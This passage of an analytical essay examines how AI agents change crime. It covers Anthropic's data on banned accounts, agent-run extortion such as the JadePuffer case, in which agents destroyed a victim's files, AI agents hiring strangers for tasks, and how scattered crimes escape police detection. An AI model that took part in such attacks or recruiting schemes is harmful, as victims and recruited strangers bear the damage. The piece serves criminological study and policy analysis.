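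People still made the decisions that mattered most to them. They chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had found and worked out how to make money from it. Anthropic concludes that AI lowers the cost of an attack (c in the earlier profit formula) but leaves the potential payoff (V) largely unchanged.

### What did 832 banned accounts use AI for?

Anthropic acknowledges that these cases are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looks more broadly at 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches what each account had done to a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

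About 69% of these users had the model develop tools, chiefly malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, a task for an experienced intruder.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings of how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. They added the ratings because multiplying them would give zero to someone who had built working malicious software but had no known victim. The score therefore ranks accounts by how much concern they deserve and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The 54 accounts that used AI to move through networks averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

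The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think that offenders are handing more of the live attack to AI, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also conclude that more offenders are using AI, but their sample cannot establish this because it includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse. An account is not necessarily one person, and none of these figures measures the number of victims.

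The number of techniques an offender uses is also a poor guide to the scale of the attacks. The largely automated Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025 had a risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

Anthropic sees only how its own models are used, so it will miss offenders who use a competitor's. It will also miss those careful enough to escape notice. It can also overestimate the damage, because it sees what a user asked for more clearly than what happened to the victim. It described the 17 organisations only as "potentially" affected.

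### Why were many criminals slow to adopt agents?

In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026), researchers named three obstacles to criminals' use of AI: they had limited access to the best models, the models were expensive, and the old methods still worked. These obstacles were weakening, because open-weight models were catching up and underground markets had begun to sell AI hacking services. Hackers had also become more comfortable using AI for parts of a familiar routine instead of trying to automate a whole attack.

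The same article describes the JadePuffer case, in which one hacker automated most of an extortion attack. According to the security company Sysdig, the hacker's agents broke in, stole data and negotiated with the victim. But the agents may have invented the Bitcoin address for the ransom, and they permanently damaged the victim's files. A victim who paid might have sent the money to no one and received nothing. In another case, a lone hacker took 72 hours to complete an attack that would normally have taken weeks.

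By the autumn, the FBI was treating such attacks as a general threat. In a warning on 13 November 2026, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), it said criminals had been using a free agent program since at least August. The program's developer said it was for authorised security tests. Some attacks went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours, and the FBI says small groups can now run several campaigns at once on a scale they could not manage before. In one campaign, attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers of a single backup service. The FBI does not say how many attempts worked.

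The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies still circulate. The attackers mostly ran it on Chinese models, so Anthropic would have seen little of this activity.

The FBI published a second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), on 5 December. (An executive order now requires the term "super intelligence" for AI.) The FBI presents the program as one example of a wider shift to "largely automated cyberattacks", but does not give the number of offenders or victims. It also announced no arrests, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

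The FBI also says that people with minimal expertise can now run complex attacks. *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, by incident responders at Arete, is more sceptical and argues that AI adds efficiency at scale but doesn't replace technical skill. Both could be right if unskilled attackers are now breaching many poorly defended organisations, while breaching well-defended ones still requires an expert.

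### More victims for each offender, or only faster attacks?

Security companies count the victims that ransomware groups name on their websites. Check Point counted 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026, a record, according to *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026). Comparitech separately counted 2,627, also a record, according to *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026).

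If agents had greatly increased what each offender can do, the number of victims should have grown much faster than the number of groups. The table compares the two. The earliest figures come from GuidePoint Security's *Q3 2025 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2025). The rest are Check Point's counts, taken from Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) and *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*, from Davison, and from Lagonsin's *Ransomware victim numbers flat as active groups hit record* (2026).

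| Quarter | Source | Victims named | Active groups | Victims per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | GuidePoint Security | 1,048 | 49 | 21 |
| July–September 2025 | GuidePoint Security | 1,576 | 77 | 20 |
| July–September 2025 | Check Point Research | about 1,600 | 85 | 19 |
| January–March 2026 | Check Point Research | 2,122 | over 70 | about 30 |
| April–June 2026 | Lagonsin; Davison | 2,139 | 91 | 24 |
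| July–September 2026 | Davison | 2,830 | 117 | 24 |

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the number of named victims rose by about 76% and the number of groups by 38%, so the average group named roughly a quarter more victims. This increase was modest, and the average had been higher at the start of 2026. The offender with 17 targets in a month had nearly three times as many as the average group of the time, which named about six victims.

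However, a group is a poor proxy for a single offender. A group's victim count can double because affiliates join it, as Qilin's did. Of the 117 groups, 42 were new, and some of those may each be one person. Victims also differ in importance. Google Cloud notes that the group with the most claims in winter 2024–25 had often only stolen data from websites. More seriously, these counts omit anyone who extorts victims without running a leak site, which may include many lone offenders.

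Coveware classes attackers who belong to no group as lone wolves. They were its largest category in the second quarter of 2026, with 17% of cases, but fell to 6% in the third quarter, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The second-quarter percentages fit a total of 99 cases, so the drop may be from 17 cases to about six. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a surge.

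Ransom payments have not risen with the number of attacks. Chainalysis found that claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, but it traced $820 million in payments, almost the same as its first figure for 2024, $813 million. The average claimed attack therefore brought in about a third less, and only 28% of victims paid.

Stealing data without locking files suits an offender who wants to attack quickly, but it gives the victim less reason to pay. In Coveware's data, the share of such victims who paid fell to 15% in the second quarter of 2026 and then rose slightly. By contrast, Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* survey found that 48% of victims whose files were locked paid, close to the average of the previous four years. Victims have also learned that criminals may keep stolen data after promising to delete it. Police discovered in 2024 that the LockBit group had done so, and after someone reportedly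 paid a ransom over the Klue theft, a second gang turned out to have samples of the data.

Faster attacks don't necessarily bring a proportional increase in victims. Suppose a lone offender spends 21 days breaking in and stealing data, then five days reviewing the data and bargaining. He can attack 14 organisations a year. If agents cut the first stage to three days, he can attack about 45, so making that stage seven times faster gives him just over three times as many victims. If the agents also work on new victims while he bargains with earlier ones, the five days he spends on each victim limit him to 73 a year.

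The evidence that attacks have become faster is strong, since Anthropic, the FBI and private investigators all describe attacks that took hours or days instead of weeks. Some individuals have also used agents to attack more organisations at once than one person could plausibly have managed alone. But as of early December 2026, there is no good evidence that the typical extortionist has many more victims than before, and even less that he has many more paying victims. Police could settle the question with servers seized from ransomware groups, if the records on them identify which affiliate attacked whom. If agents have let one person extort many more organisations, the number of victims per affiliate should have risen severalfold since 2024, with the largest increase among affiliates who used agents.

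## What happens when a crime still needs people on the spot?

An extortionist can attack a company from another continent, but someone has to be there to burn down a warehouse or beat up a witness, and stolen money usually has to pass through a bank account in a real person's name. The operator still needs people for this, but instead of trusted accomplices he can hire strangers who each do a single task, do not know him and may not know what the task is for. Gangs and Russian intelligence services have been hiring such people across Europe for several years. They have used human recruiters, so their results give some idea of what an operator could gain by leaving the recruiting to AI agents.

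### Violence as a paid service

Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses the term "violence as a service" for serious violence that one person orders and another carries out for a fee. Albanian Daily News' *Ordering Violence from Abroad* (2026) describes a chain that may include an instigator who orders and finances the attack, a recruiter who finds someone to commit it, and facilitators who arrange weapons, transport or payment.

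Recruiters approach teenagers on gaming sites, social media and messaging apps, and offer them money, status or belonging. Some of the children they target are only 13, according to ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026). Swedish gangs have a particular reason to use children, because Sweden does not prosecute anyone under 15 (Blackburn, *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests*, 2026). Hiring young people also reduces the risk to the criminal network and shields it from the police (Riehle, *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service*, 2025).

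The recruits are amateurs, and some of them attack the wrong people. In March 2025 a teenager opened fire on a group of boys who had just left a gym in Stockholm, killing a 16-year-old and wounding another boy. Swedish investigators told ABC News that someone had recruited the gunman to kill. The dead boy's mother said her son had been in the wrong place at the wrong time. Europol's arrest figures do not measure how often recruits fail, so it is unclear how typical this case is.

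In April 2025 Europol set up a task force called GRIMM, which now includes 11 countries. By June 2026 it had made nearly 300 arrests and linked more than 1,500 people to violence as a service, most of them suspects and their associates. In the task force's first six months, police arrested 84 recruiters, 63 people suspected of carrying out or planning attacks, 40 people who had helped in other ways, and six instigators, according to TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network*. Instigators were about 3% of those arrested. That figure doesn't measure an instigator's chance of arrest, because one instigator may order many attacks and so employ many of the others.

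Police do sometimes reach the organisers. They arrested six "High Value Targets" in GRIMM's first year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’* (2026). In August and September 2026, police in Spain, Morocco and France arrested five more people suspected of organising violence or recruiting for it from abroad. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026) reports that one of them, a 21-year-old Swede, is a suspect in around 20 serious offences. He allegedly trained young recruits to kill and supplied their weapons, and an organiser who does that much for his recruits gives them more to tell the police.

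### Sabotage for a few hundred euros

Russia began to rely on hired strangers after European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. The risk firm Dragonfly found that Russian officers carried out 64% of the incidents it recorded in Europe before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024 (cited in Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) also describes the Kremlin outsourcing work after it had lost many of its own agents.

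The most detailed account of the recruits is *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT). ICCT and the think tank GLOBSEC attribute 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 to Russia and have identified 172 perpetrators. About 95% had no formal connection with Russian intelligence. Nearly all acted for money, including most of those who sympathised with the Kremlin. Handlers often started recruits on simple tasks for very little money, then raised the difficulty and the pay.

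About half the perpetrators travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards. Most of them earned a few hundred euros, but the 26 people with clear pro-Kremlin views often received several thousand, which ICCT attributes to their willingness to attempt more sophisticated attacks.

Recruiters work through Telegram, TikTok and gaming sites. They look for teenagers, migrants and older people who served in the Soviet military, according to research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, cited in Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe*. But many recruits already knew the person who approached them. Friends played a crucial part in recruiting the young, and handlers also used contacts in prison. Many refugees from occupied parts of Ukraine heard from someone they knew before the war.

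About 90% of the recruits acted with at least one other person, and prosecutors in Lithuania and Poland charged at least 20 people over a single plot, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Paying strangers can therefore still produce small groups whose members know one another and can inform on one another, even if none of them can identify the organiser.

Most of the known attacks went ahead. According to *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus*, the perpetrators carried out 89 of the 110 incidents in the think tanks' earlier report, and the authorities foiled 21. That 81% success rate counts every attack that took place as a success, whatever damage it did, and the incidents range from graffiti to arson. Some attacks failed for lack of skill. In September 2024 two men travelled from Spain to Lithuania to burn military equipment meant for Ukraine but could not set it alight. The organisers also sent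 a Cuban to assess the damage, so they had to pay for supervision as well as for the attack.

Failure matters less when the aim is to cause alarm. RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) quotes one of its researchers, Kinga Redlowska, who argues that even a failed attack serves Russia by spreading fear and using up security resources. But the sabotage campaign has not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine, its larger aim, according to a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS).

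A saboteur's chance of arrest is probably much lower than ICCT's dataset suggests, because ICCT can seldom attribute an attack to Russia until an investigation has identified someone. Its 151 incidents are therefore mostly ones in which the police made progress. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone and rarely identified the perpetrators, whereas ICCT attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Many of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia.

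Arrests seldom reach the people who gave the orders. Only one case in the dataset involved operatives of the Russian security services, and nine others involved people with ties to them. Serbian police arrested 11 men over a series of provocations in France and Germany, but the man who had reportedly trained them remained at large. *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, names a dance instructor in Russia as the recruiter of at least a dozen people across four EU countries. European police can do little with his name while he stays in Russia. Police have more success with intermediaries outside Russia. In October 2026 Turkey detained 85 members of a gang it linked to an arson attack in Poland, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026).

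Some strangers will commit physical sabotage for pay, so the forecast that it would stay rare unless they did now needs revising. According to The Insider, the IISS found that unskilled recruits are by far the largest group in Russia's operations, and that some do not know what is in the packages they carry. The institute counted 14 arson attacks in the year to September 2026, up from seven, and 11 incidents with explosives, up from four. These are small numbers for a whole continent, considering that the organiser is a state, which, unlike an ordinary criminal, can pay for failures and shelter its recruiters.

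### Money mules

Fraudsters and extortionists also hire strangers as money mules. Recruiters offer easy work passing on payments for a commission. Some mules know the money is stolen, and others are victims of romance fraud who think they are helping a partner.

In their work on stolen passwords, Florêncio and Herley also explained that the loss falls on the mule who moves the money. A bank can usually reverse a transfer made with a stolen password, so the thief needs a mule to accept the transfer and send on a payment that the bank cannot reverse. When the bank reverses the transfer, it takes the money back from the mule. He is also the easiest person for the police to find, because the account is in his name. The organiser is at least one payment further away, and often in another country.

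Mules can also cheat the organiser. A saboteur usually gets most of his pay after he does the work, but a mule holds the organiser's money from the start. If he receives $1,000 and his commission is $100, he gains an extra $900 by keeping it all, and the organiser cannot take him to court. An organiser who trusts each mule with less money loses less to theft but needs more mules.

The same problem arises in any crime where the hired stranger has to hand something over. Someone paid by an anonymous employer to steal televisions can keep them. Hired strangers are therefore better suited to crimes meant to cause damage or fear than to crimes meant to bring in goods or money. This supports the earlier forecast that cheap agents will change organised shop theft very little.

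### Does hiring strangers make coordination cheaper?

A stranger who knows only his own task adds little to the risk of betrayal. He is also easy to replace and expects no share of the proceeds. But he is less reliable, and may take an advance and disappear, or attack the wrong person. He may also leave evidence that a professional would avoid leaving, such as camera footage or a phone that still holds all his instructions.

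Anyone an organiser tries to recruit might report him to the police. Suppose one person in 100 accepts an offer, and one in 1,000 of the others reports it. To hire ten people, he has to approach about 1,000, and there is a 63% chance that at least one reports him. AI agents could send those 1,000 messages for a few dollars, but the chance of a report would be the same, and it might rise if people learned to recognise such offers.

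Agents could most easily take over the recruiter's work. A recruiter spends his time writing to young people, persuading them and passing on instructions, much as a worker in a fraud compound does. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, people came to trust an AI agent at least as much as a briefly trained human. If an agent did the recruiting, the instigator would save the recruiter's pay and, more importantly, would no longer depend on a person who could name him. Recruiters were the largest group among GRIMM's early arrests, so police would lose their best human link between the attacker and the person who ordered the attack. Payment records and the agent's own messages might replace some of the evidence a recruiter could have given.

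Facilitators would be harder to replace, because someone still has to obtain a weapon or drive a car. An agent also could not easily imitate an old friend from Donbas. Agents would make it easier to find and instruct people, but would help much less with equipping them or making sure they do the job. Agents would be most useful for simple tasks, where one recruit is as good as another and the organiser can accept frequent failure.

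### A website where AI agents hire people

Besides Telegram, AI agents can hire people through RentAHuman, a website that was listing jobs by February 2026. Agents connect to the site directly and post tasks for people to do. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) found requests to take a photograph, attend a meeting, taste a food product and survey the quality of a high school in Haiti. Another request was for somebody to meet an agent's user outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

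Much less is known about how people use the site. A posted task may never be accepted, and a user may have written it himself as a joke. Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, describes the site's users as an experimental crowd of coders and "grifters", some of whom want material to post online. He says that it is unclear how the site is run and funded, and that some users call it a scam. He treats the site as a prototype, which is reasonable because neither he nor Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* gives a figure for completed tasks. The site had not replied to Help Net Security's request for comment when the article appeared.

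Krook also thinks agents could hire people through ordinary freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, if a user gave the agents a login and a way to pay. Those sites have far more workers but may screen the tasks.

### Has an AI agent organised a physical crime?

Krook's April 2026 paper documents no physical crime that an AI agent organised by hiring people. The accounts of GRIMM's arrests and of Russian sabotage don't either, and the known recruiters in those cases are human. Catherine De Bolle, who led Europol until May 2026, told ABC News that AI and young people's presence online had made things "heaven for criminal networks", but she did not describe a case that an agent had organised.

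In the cases that Krook does cite, the offender acted in person and the chatbot hired nobody. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in 2021 over his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, which a chatbot had encouraged. Help Net Security notes that, according to the sentencing judge, he had intended to kill before he talked to the chatbot. Another man used ChatGPT for information before he blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. The closest documented case of AI working alongside hired people is probably the dating business that Anthropic described, where a model suggested replies for paid recruits to send. But a company had recruited them, and the deception took place online.

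An AI's role in organising a crime could go unnoticed. A teenager who receives his instructions by text cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote them, and if the police arrest only him, they may not find out either. Evidence of the AI's role would have to come from the organiser's devices or from the company that ran the agent.

### Who is guilty if the workers did not know?

Krook argues that an agent could split a crime into tasks that each look harmless and give each one to a different worker. The tasks might all be legal, and no worker would know enough to recognise the plan. Human organisers already do something similar when they hire couriers who do not know what they are carrying. An agent would make it easier to divide the work and manage many people at once.

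An organiser can divide a crime in this way only up to a point. Renting a van looks harmless, but the final act usually does not, so whoever carries it out must either know what he is doing or believe a very good lie. In Krook's example of a bank robbery, the hired workers help only with the preparations, and the user robs the bank himself.

English law has long dealt with people who take part in a crime without knowing it. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who uses an innocent person to commit a crime is guilty as if he had committed it himself. The innocent agent may be a child under ten, an insane person, or someone who lacks the guilty knowledge that the offence requires. Krook cites an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, unaware of the poison, passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, but not his wife, of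 murder.

A worker who knows the plan can be guilty as an accessory. He must know the "essential matters" of the offence, in the words of a 1950 judgment, and Krook thinks deliberately avoiding the truth may also be enough.

Krook sees a "responsibility gap" because the planner in his scenarios may be software, which the law cannot convict. He considers five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the AI agent, its developer or the hired worker would be liable:

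| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime that its user did not want | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users direct the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
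| Many agents direct one another | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

By his count, someone is clearly liable in one of the 20 combinations, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and nobody is liable in nine. These totals overstate the gap. Five of the nine are the AI agent, which he counts once in every scenario, although nobody would count a criminal's tool, such as a burglar's van, as a party that escapes punishment. Another is the user who can't be identified. If that user ordered the crime, he is already guilty under existing law, and the difficulty is finding him and proving it.

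An operator who intends a crime therefore gains no legal immunity by using an agent or by keeping his workers ignorant. Krook accepts this and calls the criminal user's case "straightforward", because the user would be liable as an accessory or for conspiracy even if he left the final act to others. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the workers' ignorance also shifts responsibility to the planner. The gap is real when an agent commits a crime that its user neither wanted nor foresaw. But nobody set out to commit a crime in that case, so it has little to do with offenders who use agents in place of accomplices.

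Krook proposes new offences for all three human parties. Users would face strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent or negligence, for risks that are common knowledge. He compares these users to the keeper of a dangerous animal that escapes. A separate offence would cover anyone who knowingly bypasses an AI model's safeguards, though he acknowledges that it could catch researchers with good reasons for doing so. This offence would be useful against operators because prosecutors could prove it from conversation records even if the planned crime never took place.

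Krook would also hold hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, and suggests they might have a duty to check suspicious tasks, such as a request to accept a huge transfer of money. This is his weakest proposal. It might discourage some money mules, but a courier cannot investigate every parcel, and the people who take such work are often poor, young or new to the country. Krook warns that police may be tempted to pursue the worker when the worker is the only person they can identify.

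He suggests judging an AI company's state of mind by its systems and policies, as Australian law can, so that prosecutors need not find one guilty executive. He would also add strict liability for harms to society as a whole, as for chemical pollution. That would give AI companies a stronger reason to watch for agents that recruit people for crimes, but it would be hard to apply to an open-weight model that an operator runs on his own computer.

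## What do police lose when one offender's crimes are scattered across the map?

A burglar usually steals in places he knows, fairly near home, and several police methods depend on that habit. An operator who makes hoax calls or sends fraudulent messages isn't tied to a place in this way, and one who hires strangers can order an arson in a town he has never visited. Even if he commits many crimes, they look like isolated incidents on a map, mixed in with other people's crimes. How much the police lose depends on which of their methods need crimes to be close together.

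### Why crime clusters

*The Law of Crime Concentration and the Criminology of Place* (Weisburd, 2015) compared police records from seven American cities and Tel Aviv by street segment, meaning both sides of a street between two intersections. Half the crime took place on 4.2% to 6% of the segments in the five large cities, and on 2.1% to 3.5% in the three small ones.

These shares hardly changed over time. Seattle recorded about 28,500 fewer incidents in 2004 than in 1989, but half the crime each year in that period took place on 4.6% to 5.8% of its street segments. Weisburd calls this the law of crime concentration. Some of the worst streets, or hot spots, are outside bad neighbourhoods, and most streets in bad neighbourhoods have little or no crime.

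"Law" may be too strong a word, because Weisburd used the cities for which he could get data and left out crimes at intersections, which were a third of the total in Redlands, California. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar's *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration* builds on work showing that concentration can partly be a mechanical result of how much crime a city has. If a town with 5,000 streets has 100 robberies, they can't occur on more than 2% of the streets, even if the robbers choose streets at random. But this explains little of the concentration in Redlands, which had 5,841 crimes a year on 4,674 street segments. If those crimes had fallen at random, half of them would have been on about 22% of the segments, but half were actually on 2.1%.

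One reason crime clusters is that opportunities are uneven. Weisburd suggests that in Brooklyn Park, a Minnesota suburb, a few streets, such as those with public housing developments, may account for much of the crime. The other is that offenders prefer places they know. O'Leary (2011), in *Modeling Criminal Distance Decay*, cites a Dutch study of 4,657 commercial robberies, which found that offenders were more than eight times as likely to strike in an area where they had once lived as in a comparable area where they had not. Neither reason applies much to an offender who works by phone, because nearly everyone has a phone and calling a stranger 1,000 miles away is as easy as calling a neighbour.

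### Burglars who come back

After a burglary, nearby homes are at higher risk for a while. Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues (2007), in *Space-Time Patterns of Risk*, tested this in ten areas across five countries with a method developed to check whether childhood leukaemia was contagious. They counted the pairs of burglaries that were close in both space and time, then shuffled the dates at random 999 times to see how many close pairs would arise by chance.

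In the Wirral, in north-west England, 366 pairs of burglaries happened within 100 metres and 14 days of each other. The shuffled data typically had 296 such pairs, and none of the 999 shuffles produced more than 366. In all ten areas, homes within 200 metres of a burgled house were at higher risk of burglary for at least two weeks. Criminologists call burglaries that soon follow one nearby "near repeats". Johnson and colleagues left out second burglaries at the same house, so the extra risk they found was to neighbours.

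The most likely explanation is that the same burglar comes back. In one study that Johnson and colleagues cite, 76% of the burglars interviewed had returned to houses they had already burgled. Police can therefore help prevent another burglary by warning the neighbours and watching the street for a fortnight. This only works if the offender's next target is near his last one. When a fraudster works through a list of phone numbers, the victim's neighbours are in no more danger than anyone else. The victim may be in more danger, because the fraudster knows that this person has paid before.

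### Patrolling hot spots

If crime keeps returning to the same few streets, police can prevent some of it by concentrating on them. *Hot spots policing* (2018, updated September 2026), from the British professional body the College of Policing, summarises two systematic reviews of this strategy. The more recent review (Turchan and Braga, 2024) combined 32 studies and found that violent crime fell by 24% at treated hot spots compared with control locations. The reduction was 35% where police tried to fix the conditions behind the crime and 16% where they used traditional tactics.

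Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, calculated a 16% reduction in crime of all kinds across 60 tests. Earlier reviews of much the same evidence had called the effect small, but they used a statistic that depends on how researchers turn counts into rates, so results from different studies were not comparable. Braga and Weisburd compared ratios instead. If crimes fall from 100 to 80 on patrolled streets and from 100 to 95 on other streets, the patrolled streets have 80/95, or 84%, of the crime they would otherwise have had, a 16% reduction.

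Both researchers had run some of the trials they reviewed, and the College notes that randomised trials found smaller effects than other designs. Those smaller effects were still statistically significant, and crime seldom moved to neighbouring areas. The older of the College's two reviews found a small reduction in crime in those areas too, and the 2024 review found no overall change in violent crime there.

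Hot-spot policing assumes that future crimes will happen in the same small places and that offenders will be there to notice the police. The College of Policing names deterrence and reduced opportunity as the probable mechanisms, though the reviews tested neither. A patrol car outside a school may deter a robber, but not someone phoning in a bomb threat from another state. Police can't solve the problem by patrolling everywhere, either. *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* (2024) concludes that patrols achieve more when police can direct them more precisely to particular places and times.

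### Forecasting the next crime

Some police forces have used software to choose where to patrol. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, adapted a model from seismology, where one earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. The model is called self-exciting because each event raises the expected rate of further events. It divides a city into squares 150 metres across and calculates the expected rate of crime in each:

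rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θωe^(−ωt)

Here μ is the square's long-run background rate, t is the time since each past crime, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. Suppose a square normally has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary immediately adds 0.02 to the daily rate, doubling it. The increase falls to 0.01 after a week and to 0.001 after a month.

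The trial covered 510 days across three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map from either the model or a human analyst, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. In separate tests of accuracy in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime occurred in the model's squares as in the analysts' squares. At average patrol levels, patrols that followed the model's maps reduced crime by an estimated 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58. Patrols that followed the analysts' maps had no statistically significant effect.

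The evidence that the forecasts are accurate is stronger than the evidence that they reduce crime. The 7.4% comes from comparing days with more and less patrol time, which was not assigned at random. Officers visited the squares when they had time to spare, so they may have had less time for patrols on days with a lot of crime, which would make the patrols look more effective than they were. The trial also doesn't show that the model's patrols prevented more crime than the analysts' did, because the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error. Two of the researchers co-founded PredPol, which sells such forecasts, and three others sat on its board of advisors.

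The model assumes that crime tends to recur where it has happened before, especially recently. An offender who commits 20 crimes in 20 squares slightly and temporarily raises the predicted risk in each, including squares he will never return to. If the police fed hoax calls into such a model, its predictions could send patrols to places the caller had already finished with. In practice, though, the model relied heavily on lasting hot spots. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the squares it flagged were the same the next day and 62% were the same a month later.

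### Working back to an offender's home

Geographic profiling uses the locations of an offender's known crimes to estimate where he is based. Rossmo, a criminologist who helped develop the method, described it as calculating the probability that the offender lives in each area and mapping the results. Police can then start with the suspects who live in the most likely areas.

Suppose the chance that a burglar chooses a house halves with each extra kilometre from his home. Police have linked three burglaries to him, which are 1, 1 and 2 kilometres from square A, and 4, 5 and 6 kilometres from square B. The distances total 4 kilometres for A and 15 for B, a difference of 11, so the three burglaries are 2^11, or 2,048, times as likely if he lives in A as if he lives in B.

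An offender is less likely to choose a particular spot the farther it is from his home, a pattern called distance decay. O'Leary points out that most of his crimes may still happen away from home, because there are more places to choose from farther out. If T(r) is the chance that he chooses a particular spot at distance r, and D(r) is the chance that he travels that distance, then D(r) = 2πr × T(r). The ring between one and two kilometres from his home has three times the area of the circle inside it. Even if he is half as likely to choose any given spot in the ring, he will commit one and a half times as many crimes there as in the circle. Software that ignored this could lead police to look for him in the wrong place.

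Tests of geographic profiling have had mixed results. O'Leary cites a study of 76 series of commercial robberies around Helsinki in which profiling narrowed the search to about 5% of the study area. But a study in Baltimore County, Maryland, found that none of the profiling systems did significantly better than simple measures of the centre of the crimes.

Geographic profiling assumes that an offender has one stable base and that distance affects where he commits crimes. If distance has no effect, O'Leary notes, police cannot infer his base from the crime locations. The same three hoax calls would be equally likely whether the caller was based in square A or square B, so the profile would not favour any area. When an operator hires strangers, a profile might at best locate the stranger, and even that is doubtful if he travelled for the job, as about half of the perpetrators in the ICCT's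 sabotage data did.

Maps may still help with computer crimes that have a physical part. Someone who skims cards has to go to a card reader, and someone who shops with a stolen card may have to go to a till. Butkovic, Mrdovic and colleagues (2018) tested geographic profiling on real police cases of card skimming and of deceptive messages aimed at particular people. Thodelius, Björk and colleagues (2024), in *Fraud events in the coolest of neighbourhoods*, applied place-based criminology to credit card fraud in Gothenburg.

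### Ten extra crimes in one district, or one in each of ten

An analyst can notice that a district has more crime than usual without any theory of how offenders move. If crimes occur independently at a steady average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average. A district that averages five offences a month has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a month with 15 is about 4.5 standard deviations above average.

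The table shows the results if one offender adds ten offences in a month. The last column is the chance of a count at least that high without his offences.

| What the analyst counts | Expected | Recorded | Standard deviations above average | Chance without the offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One district that has all ten extra offences | 5 | 15 | 4.5 | 1 in 4,400 |
| One of ten districts that have one extra each | 5 | 6 | 0.4 | 38% |
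| Those ten districts together | 50 | 60 | 1.4 | 9% |
| Only the cases in those ten districts that share a trace | 2 | 12 | 7.1 | 1 in 730,000 |

In a district that averages five offences a month, ten extra should prompt an investigation. If those ten are spread across ten such districts, the one extra in each should not, because each district would have six or more offences in 38% of months anyway. Combining the ten districts' counts helps only a little because it also combines their ordinary variation, and an analyst would need to know which ten to combine. Across 1,000 such districts, ten extra offences would raise the total only 0.14 standard deviations above the average of 5,000.

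The last row assumes that all ten of his crimes share a trace, such as an odd phrase, that normally appears in two of the 50 unrelated cases. Counting only cases with the trace removes the other 48 without losing any of his. Police therefore have to link cases by content as well as pool them across districts. The wider they search, the rarer the trace has to be. Across 1,000 districts, a trace that appears in 4% of unrelated cases would turn up 200 times without him, and his ten crimes would raise that count by only 0.7 standard deviations. For his crimes to raise it by seven standard deviations, the trace would have to appear in only about one unrelated case in 2,500.

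Scattering hides a small series of crimes better than a large one. If each of 100 districts expects five offences and one offender adds one more to each, the combined total is 100 above the expected 500. That is 4.5 standard deviations, the same as ten extra offences in one district. Somebody would have to add up the districts' figures to notice the rise, and the total wouldn't show that one person was responsible.

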